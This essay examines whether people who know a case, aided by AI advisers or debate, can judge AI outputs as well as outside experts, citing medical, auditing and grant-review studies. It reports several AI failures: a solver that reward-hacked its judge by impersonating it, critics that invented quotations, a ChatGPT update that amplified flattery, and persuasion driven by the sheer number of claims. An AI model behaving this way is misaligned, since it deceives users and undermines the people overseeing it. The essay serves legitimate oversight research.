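Facts transfer best when someone has thought to ask for them. In one study in Castillo and colleagues' review, doctors needed to know whether a child's feeding tube was in the right place. Radiologists reported its position in 95% of cases when the request asked about it, and in 4 of 13 cases when it didn't. In another study, before an abdominal scan, 100 patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, past operations and where it hurt. After reading the answers, one radiologist identified the cause of the pain in 7 more patients, and a second did so in 4 more. The patients already knew the missing facts, and a form was enough to collect them.

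Facts about what did not happen are easier to leave out. *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters* (2025) tested letters that a language model wrote for standardised cases. The letters scored at least 95% for the patient's details and main complaint but 73% for what doctors had already tried. They often omitted normal findings that a specialist needs to rule out diagnoses, for example that a patient with memory loss still knew where she was. AI systems can make letters less work to write, but choosing what to include remains difficult. These cases also did not test whether a model could find out something that nobody had recorded.

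Sometimes no list of facts prepared in advance is enough. Even the professionals' top five facts only narrowed the gap in Kempermann and colleagues' safety scores. A letter about the 80-year-old woman could record her kidney function, her falls, the date she stopped each tablet and her dislike of feeling dizzy. But whether she would accept some dizziness to avoid another hospital stay depends on how likely each is on a particular dose, and the pharmacologist has to work that out before anyone can ask her.

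## Whether expertise can be lent to someone who knows the case

The family doctor could avoid much of this back-and-forth by judging the plan herself with help from an AI adviser. The adviser would explain how the four heart drugs act together, estimate how likely dizziness is at each dose and point out anything that looks dangerous. The doctor would add what she knows about the woman. If this help let her judge the plan nearly as well as a pharmacologist, she would have little reason to consult one who doesn't know the woman.

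In the simple model, AI help raises *r*, the share of general soundness that the context holder can assess. She doesn't have to match the expert, because she already knows more about the fit. She becomes the better judge once

*r* > 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *g*)/*g*.

Suppose soundness accounts for 70% of the variation in quality and fit accounts for the rest. If the expert knows nothing about the case, the doctor matches the expert when she can assess 57% of the soundness. If a letter lets the expert assess half of the fit, the doctor needs 79%. The earlier examples assumed that she could assess 25% without help, so an adviser would have to more than double that.

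### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to test this kind of help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parties: a non-expert, an AI system that can do the task but may not share the non-expert's aims, and an expert. The non-expert does the task with the AI system's help, and researchers score the result against the expert's answer. The expert gives no help, because the aim is to learn how people could supervise AI systems when no expert is available. Ideally, the non-expert also ends up with good reasons to be confident in the answer.

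Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. People who chatted with a language model while answering exam questions and questions about stories did better than either the model alone or unaided people. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions lead to longer chats. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants mostly answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. People could outperform both the model and unaided people this way without checking the model's reasoning.

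They consider this a weakness because the benefit will shrink as AI systems gain all the knowledge the participants have. The finding is more encouraging for a context holder, because even a much better model may lack the facts of her case. "Answer what I know and defer on the rest" could remain a good strategy for the family doctor, if the adviser is reliable and she can tell which questions she can answer herself.

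Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants had little knowledge of their own to contribute. They gave 192 people questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model got three out of four right when asked directly. Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, slightly less than if they had accepted every answer it gave.

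### Debate when the judge can see everything

Debate is supposed to give the judge a better option than deferring, by pointing out weaknesses in an answer that she might have missed. In the experiments with hidden stories, the debaters supplied facts, but an adviser to the family doctor would need to supply expertise.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate without an information gap in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker language models as judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the questions directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. The models are long out of date, but the result was an early sign that debate's success with stories hidden from the judge might not carry over to gaps in skill.

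*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

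Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tried. It raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues say the critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks its claims instead of just summarising them. This is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

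A good AI adviser would probably meet the first condition for a family doctor, since it would know more pharmacology than she does. It is less certain that she would check its claims. If it warns of a drug interaction, she can look it up, but with ten minutes per patient she may take its word. Further rounds of argument were found to add nothing measurable to the critic's opening statement, so she might need only a single written critique, which should make the help easier to use.

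### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence on human judges. They collected 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models. One statement in each pair was true and the other was false but plausible. The statements in one pair differ on whether the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022 or the first petascale one, which would be a thousand times slower.

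Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, participants instead questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. The study analysed 507 judgments by people without expertise in the topics, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

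| Condition | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, tested on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

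The last row reuses answers from people in other conditions, combined into groups. Discussion added little or nothing to what people had learned from the debate, and counting their votes separately gave the best result. Confidence was also informative. Among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, 74% were right. So a doctor who still felt unsure after hearing both sides would have a reason to call the pharmacologist.

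The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the effect of debate. Guessing would give 50%, and the percentages imply that this group had only 92 members, so its low starting score may have been partly bad luck. In a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also read a debate about the claim they had just judged. Pooling all three gives an increase from about 48% to 59%, and 59% is clearly better than guessing.

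Carro and colleagues tested no experts and had none check the statements, so how far this is from expert accuracy is unknown. Someone who works with supercomputers would surely know what Frontier was, so specialists might get nearly everything right in their own fields. If they scored 95%, debate would have closed 17% of the gap between guessing and expert accuracy (7.6 of 45 percentage points), and weighted voting 34%. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates closed 80% of the equivalent gap, probably in part because they saw verified quotations from the story. Carro and colleagues' judges had nothing reliable to check the arguments against.

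By the simple model's rough estimate, the family doctor would have to pick the sounder of two drafts about 77% of the time to assess 57% of the soundness, and a success rate of 57.6% corresponds to only 6%. She should do much better than that, because she has medical training and Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few people know. But their results give little support to the idea that a short debate can enable a lay person, such as the patient's daughter, to substitute for a pharmacologist.

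Weaker AI judges gained less from debate than people did. Most already had many of the facts and started at around 85% accuracy or higher. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Larger panels of AI judges were not reliably more accurate than smaller ones.

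Debate may also work differently when judges already hold strong views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 with judges who held opposing prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that people gained less from debate in that study than in their own. But the judges in Carro and colleagues' study started from lower accuracy, which left more room to improve, so the comparison doesn't show that strong beliefs caused the smaller gain.

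### Advisers that know more than they can get across

Developers could train an AI adviser to help a weaker judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied debate as a source of training rewards. One of Google's Gemini models attempted maths problems, and a weaker model without an answer key decided whether each solution was right. The weaker model's verdicts determined the reward.

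Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge accepted more and more answers while the solver's accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued.

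A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more closely on lending expertise. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

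Training an adviser to win arguments can also make it less trustworthy. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to look for faults in everything, because it earned a reward only for rejections. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Against a weakened judge, it often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues saw a similar problem in a separate 2026 experiment, in which solvers became more accurate but critics misled the judge with spurious objections. All of these judges were AI models. A family doctor may be harder to fool, but she too would be judging arguments about a subject her adviser knows better.

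Advisers can also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a protocol in which two AI advisers with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may change its answer. A weaker AI judge then reads the exchange. On very difficult exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

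Jiang and colleagues' own analysis suggests that when the advisers usually agree, the result depends mostly on them and hardly at all on the judge. The protocol therefore comes closer to replacing the judge's expertise than to adding to it. This might suit a family doctor, who could treat the pharmacology as settled and concentrate on whether the plan fits her patient. But the protocol assumes honest advisers, and a judge who merely accepts their consensus would not notice if they were both wrong.

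### Following the adviser into its mistakes

Advice helps only if people can tell when to ignore it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 lay people to judge from photographs whether moles were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI system was right on 10 of them. AI help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The size of the change depended on whether the AI was right and on how it presented its advice.

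| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important parts of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations were the most persuasive, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When it was wrong, the language model (GPT-4V, now an old one) still produced plausible reasons, for example that the two halves of a harmless mole didn't match. On these figures, written explanations raise overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 61% of the time. Lay people also rejected some good advice. The AI alone was right 83% of the time, and they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

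Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. AI help raised the share of correct first answers by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. Zewe's MIT news article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors. The data don't quite show this, because the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would leave the figure unchanged.

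A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. More of the students than of the doctors counted as "deferential", meaning they were right only on images where the AI was also right. But that definition would also fit people who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the other images, so the study makes it likely, but not certain, that training helps people resist bad advice.

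Time and money do not necessarily make up for a lack of expertise. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Domain experts had thought only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to be productive.

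After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A long answer contains many true statements, and verifying each one may increase a person's trust in the conclusion, even when the conclusion is wrong. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 freelancers, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers made the freelancers less accurate.

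Showing people arguments for both answers may reduce the problem. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, this made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but people who saw both sides were right more often when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to combine human and AI raters to check facts in AI answers. Relying on the AI rater when it was confident and on people otherwise gave more accurate results than using either alone. Help from an AI assistant made the human raters more accurate still. They relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

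For the family doctor, this suggests an adviser that shows her the relevant page of the prescribing guide and leaves her to judge the plan. It also suggests letting the AI settle routine points, such as the maximum dose of a common drug, where it is confident and has a good record. The adviser should not be the system that wrote the plan, or one likely to make the same mistakes, because by deferring to it she would approve the errors she is supposed to catch.

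### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested people who knew the case. Participants in Carro and colleagues' study judged claims about supercomputers, and the freelancers answered questions about law and surgery that had no connection to their own lives. The lay people in the skin study looked at strangers' moles with no medical history, whereas someone worried about her own mole would know whether it had grown since last summer. Like the lay raters in studies that compare lay people with experts, these participants usually lacked both expertise and knowledge of the case. These studies measure how much AI helps an untrained stranger, but the practical choice is often between an expert who doesn't know the case and someone who knows it and has AI help.

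A direct test could use family doctors and their own patients. Before anyone sees a draft, a researcher would interview each patient about her treatment and her wishes, and the family doctor would write a referral letter. An AI system would then write pairs of medication plans, and a specialist not involved in the judging would plant a fault in one plan of each pair. Some faults would concern soundness, such as a dose too high for weak kidneys, and others fit, such as a tablet that the patient said had made her faint. The judges would pick the better plan. Because the researchers would know where the faults are, the reference standard would not depend on either kind of judge's opinion.

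| Judge | What the judge has | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own doctor | Knowledge of the patient | Shows what she can do alone |
| The patient's own doctor | Knowledge of the patient and an AI adviser | Shows how much expertise the adviser lends |
| Another family doctor | The referral letter and an AI adviser | Separates knowledge of the patient from medical training |
| A pharmacologist | The referral letter | Represents the usual outside expert |
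| A pharmacologist | The referral letter and an AI adviser | Gives the expert the same help |

The last row is necessary for a fair comparison because AI help might also improve the pharmacologist's judgments. The adviser would also have to be wrong at a known rate, sometimes missing a fault and sometimes objecting to a good plan, so that the researchers could see whether its errors mislead doctors. Each judge would choose a plan before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

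The results would let researchers estimate two of the simple model's unknowns. They could estimate *r* from how well the patient's doctor detects faults of soundness with AI help, and *h* from how well the pharmacologist detects faults of fit from the letter. The study would need to be fairly large. If soundness and fit matter equally, the pharmacologist learns nothing useful from the letter and the adviser raises the doctor's *r* to 0.5, the model predicts that the pharmacologist will pick the better plan 75% of the time and the doctor 83%. Researchers would need about 370 pairs of plans for each kind of judge to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or fewer if all the judges saw the same pairs.

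Some of the planted faults should require both kinds of knowledge to spot, such as the danger of combining warfarin with St John's wort, because lending expertise to someone who knows the case could help most with these. An adviser that asked the daughter what else her mother takes could immediately explain why the herbal remedy matters.

The experiment would be cheaper to run in software. Maintainers who aren't security specialists could review changes to their own project with an AI security adviser, while outside security specialists review the same changes with a written description of the project. The reference standard would be flaws that developers discovered only after release, as in the study of Chromium OS. The researchers would have to use flaws that are not yet public, because the adviser might have been trained on descriptions of published ones.

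## Whether familiarity biases the judge

An AI adviser can tell the family doctor much of what a pharmacologist knows, but it can't make her impartial. If she prescribed the four heart drugs, she may overrate a plan to restart them. The patient may prefer whichever plan agrees with her own theory about the dizziness. People usually know a case well because they have lived through it or made decisions in it, so they often care what the AI system concludes.

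### How much bias cancels an advantage

In the simple model, let *S* be the share of the variation in quality that a judge can explain. An unbiased judge's ratings then have a correlation of √*S* with true quality. Suppose the ratings also include liking, a reaction to the output that is unrelated to its quality and has variance *b*. Liking leaves the covariance between the ratings and quality at *S* but raises the variance of the ratings to *S* + *b*, so the correlation falls to *S*/√(*S* + *b*).

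If output quality is 30% general soundness and 70% fit to the case, a context holder who can assess all of the fit and a quarter of the soundness has *S* = 0.775. Liking with *b* = 0.5 lowers the correlation between her judgments and quality from 0.88 to 0.69, so she picks the better of two outputs 74% of the time instead of 84%.

| Share of quality that is general soundness | Context holder, no bias | Context holder, *b* = 0.1 | Context holder, *b* = 0.5 | Unbiased expert, no handover |
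|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

A biased judge who explains a share *S* beats an unbiased one who explains a smaller share *T*, as long as *b* is less than *S*(*S* − *T*)/*T*. In the top row, the context holder keeps her lead until *b* reaches 1.23, at which point her liking varies more than quality does. In the middle row, she loses it at 0.16. Bias is therefore most likely to change which judge is better when the two would otherwise be close.

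A bias that favours every output equally does not change the ranking, so it does not change these figures. Such a bias does matter when the judge has to approve or reject a single draft.

### Why bias does more damage in training

A biased judge choosing between two finished drafts can at worst pick the poorer one. But in training, the AI system learns to produce whatever the judge likes. Peculiar tastes matter little because they average out over thousands of users. But if most users share a taste, such as enjoying agreement, further training can make the system cater to it more and more, because an answer that is already correct can still become more flattering.

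Training the AI can also make the same people worse judges of its outputs, because *b* depends on how much the outputs differ in whatever the judge likes. If the standard deviation of flattery triples in a later system's answers, *b* rises from 0.5 to 4.5. The correlation in the example falls from 0.69 to 0.34, even though the judge's taste has not changed.

OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025 describes such a shift. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update combined a signal from users' clicks with changes to memory and other features, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The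 clicks were still informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The user trial before release was a poor way to catch the model's flattery. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly tested for the same reaction that training had rewarded. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured flattery. The testers who had doubts were experienced model designers with a sense of how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. They weren't specialists in the subjects users ask about and didn't know the users' circumstances, so the episode doesn't compare domain experts with people who know the case. Their advantage may simply have been that they weren't asking about their own lives. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts, even when user trials look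 good.

### What users approve of

People with no stake in a conversation can overlook flattery too. Chi and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's replies to posters when it played a friend, a therapist, or no role. Compared with having no role, playing a friend made it endorse posters' views more and offer fewer new perspectives, while playing a therapist had the opposite effect. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The lay raters in the study missed much of the endorsement and found the replies about equally helpful whatever the role.

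Ratings like these would not push a model towards endorsement or away from it. The people who wrote the posts weren't asked for ratings, but theirs might have pushed it towards endorsement. However, someone who has fallen out with her sister knows what her sister did, while the raters could only guess, and Chi and colleagues point out that agreement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly.

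Users have rated their own conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to find conversations in which Claude could weaken users' own judgment, for example by confirming a false belief, settling a moral question for the user, or writing the messages and plans for a personal decision. The most common kind of serious case, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they examined.

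Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the share was much smaller than average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or adopted moral judgments that weren't really theirs, but larger than average when they had adopted false beliefs.

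The low ratings partly reflect the method, because the classifier often identified such harm by the user's regret. But the contrast is plausible. A man who sent his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote and got a furious reply knows that something went wrong, and his knowledge of his own life makes him a better judge of the conversation than a stranger. A man who now believes that his colleagues are plotting against him may feel better informed than before, but that belief is part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues also could not tell how either man would have rated a more careful answer.

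Developers often train on rewards from a preference model, a system that learns to predict which answers people prefer, rather than on raw approval. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over to test a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't reduce the share of harmful ones or increase it much. This is better than expected from users' clicks, but it offers little protection.

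### Persuasion by volume

An AI system can also make people like its answer more by arguing for it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), about 4,000 people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI systems shifted people's attitudes 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

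The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made only about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely tell when their partner was unreliable. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

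Someone who checks an AI system's medication plan may be similarly impressed by a long justification. Knowledge of the subject might reduce this effect. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This is weak evidence that expertise protects a judge, because the lead compares AI with human persuaders and doesn't measure how often people accepted a false claim. Policy questions also rarely have a right answer, and the participants had no special knowledge of a case. Either kind of judge could record a view of the plan before reading the arguments for it, as in sequential unmasking.

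### Ratings after the outcome

OpenAI first attributed the flattering update to focusing too much on "short-term feedback", according to the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). One remedy is to ask users for ratings later, when they have seen what the advice led to.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes a way to do this without waiting. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for a laptop with a long battery life, and the chatbot confidently recommends one. If she rates the chat immediately, her rating depends on how good she expects the laptop to be, so training rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations. With RLHS, the shopper first decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the laptop meets her needs, and she or another AI model rates the advice after that. Training no longer rewards the chatbot for overstating the battery life, because the rating doesn't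 depend on her prediction.

The method needs a simulator with accurate information about how things turn out. That is realistic for a laptop with published test results, but the judges don't know whether the 80-year-old woman's dizziness will return. Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem, but it takes months, and luck affects the result, since she might fall even on a good plan. For some false beliefs, as with the man who suspects his colleagues, no outcome ever shows that the belief is false.

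Waiting has another benefit, because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rating given after such a delay would probably reflect much less of the AI system's influence. Waiting would also suit people who know the case. Unlike the pharmacologist, who may never find out whether the plan worked, the family doctor will learn this when she sees her patient again next month.

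### Auditors who keep the same client

Auditing lets researchers study expertise, familiarity and personal stake separately. A company pays an outside firm to check that its accounts give a fair picture. Some auditors specialise in an industry, which gives them domain expertise. An auditor who keeps the same client for years gains case context, but may come to depend on the client's fees.

*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) describes the dispute over long relationships between auditors and clients. Critics think auditors become too close to the client's managers, repeat stale routines and avoid conflicts that could lose them the business. Defenders reply that new auditors miss errors while still learning how the company works.

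Earlier studies had found that companies with new auditors tended to have lower earnings quality, meaning their reported profits were a less reliable guide to performance. Gul, Fung and Jaggi found in *Earnings quality* (2009) that this link was weaker when the auditor specialised in the client's industry, so expertise may make up for some of the missing knowledge of the client. *Does Auditor Tenure Improve Audit Quality?* reports that companies with long-serving auditors had better audits if the auditor was a specialist, but that this advantage shrank when the auditor depended on the client's fees. On these results, the harm comes from dependence on fees rather than from familiarity itself.

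However, companies that keep an auditor for a long time may differ from those that don't. A company with simple, honest accounts gives its auditor little reason to leave. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, found such differences at the start of the relationships, before familiarity could have had any effect. When they followed the same auditor and client over time, they found no evidence that audit quality changed. Growing knowledge and growing bias might have cancelled each other out, or neither might have mattered much. By contrast, Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, fitted an economic model to data and found that, in the model, longer tenure improves audits and reduces misstatements. That conclusion depends partly on how well the model describes how auditors and clients behave.

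Forced changes of auditor are more informative, because neither side chooses when the relationship ends. The United States makes the partner in charge of an audit step down after five years. The European Union requires a new partner within seven years and, generally, a new firm within ten. Florio reviewed 128 studies of such rules. Favourable and unfavourable results were about equally common up to 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. Results also varied by country, type of rotation and research method.

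In *Auditor rotation*, Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026) conclude from the most recent research that changing the whole audit firm has little effect on audit quality or makes it worse, while changing only the partner may be a better compromise. A new partner is less close to the client's managers but works with a team that still knows the business. The equivalent in medicine would be having another doctor at the same practice check the AI system's plan. That doctor could read the whole record and ask the nurse who visits the patient, but would have no earlier prescriptions of their own to defend.

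Rotation may also improve the work of the person about to leave. Florio cites the argument that departing auditors take more care in their final year because they know a successor will examine their work. A family doctor might likewise be more careful if she expected a colleague to check even a few of her decisions.

### Grant reviewers and their own fields

Outside experts also have preferences. They may have no stake in a particular patient or client, but they have usually spent their careers on one approach to their subject. Even experts with no stake can make mistakes when they hear a misleading story about a case, as the fingerprint examiners did.

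*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), by Danielle Li, measures both the knowledge and the bias of scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most of the figures here come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which describes the method in detail. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant's work if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years.

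Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Permanent committee members, who serve for four years, have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants whom the same number of reviewers had cited but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent. To measure quality, she matched each application to papers that the applicant published soon afterwards and counted how often other scientists cited them. She could do this even for rejected applications, because scientists often applied when the research was nearly finished.

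Each additional permanent committee member who was close to the applicant's work raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributes 0.5 points to bias, about as much as an applicant would gain from an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees with such a member were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. For every 100 citations an applicant's papers later received, the chance of funding rose by about 1.1 points if a permanent member was close to the work, and by 0.7 points otherwise. A weak applicant could therefore have a lower chance of funding when a permanent member was close to the work.

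Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated these applicants like any others. About 2.7% of funding decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer papers and citations. In the published version, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the drawbacks of bias. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li adds that such favouritism can still do harm by discouraging newcomers from entering a field.

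The margin is small, and the reference standard may favour the insiders. If scientists overrate work in their own field when they review grants, they may also cite it too often. Some of what looks like good judgment would then be the same bias affecting both reviews and citations. Closeness to the work also mixes domain expertise with knowledge of the case, since a reviewer who has cited an applicant knows both the field and something about that applicant's record.

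Closeness can also make experts harsher. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Random assignment makes it unlikely that those proposals were worse. Boudreau and colleagues think the pattern reflects limits in how people evaluate new ideas, and they found no sign that it came from the evaluators' private interests. However, the evaluators may have noticed real weaknesses that others missed. In code review, programmers who often reviewed each other's work gave slightly less useful comments in one project but caught more security flaws in another.

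### Using what a biased judge knows

In these fields, information seems to outweigh bias, but usually not by much. Excluding everyone close to a case would remove a known bias but make decisions slightly worse. For AI outputs, the balance probably depends on how the judgment is used. A context holder who checks one plan for one patient may know so much more than an outsider about whether it fits that she judges better even with a strong bias, as in the top row of the table. But when a developer trains on millions of immediate reactions, shared tastes accumulate, and the evidence from ChatGPT and Claude gives good reason to expect bias to outweigh information.

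In Li's theoretical model, a reviewer advises a committee on an application, and the committee cannot check the advice. If the reviewer's bias is small, the committee does best to follow the recommendation. Beyond a certain level of bias, the recommendation becomes worthless and the committee rejects the application however good it is, so the reviewer's knowledge goes unused.

The family doctor can avoid this by giving facts that someone else can check. If she says that the patient fainted twice on the same dose of the beta blocker last spring, the pharmacologist can confirm it with the patient or her daughter and act on it without having to trust the doctor's opinion of the plan.
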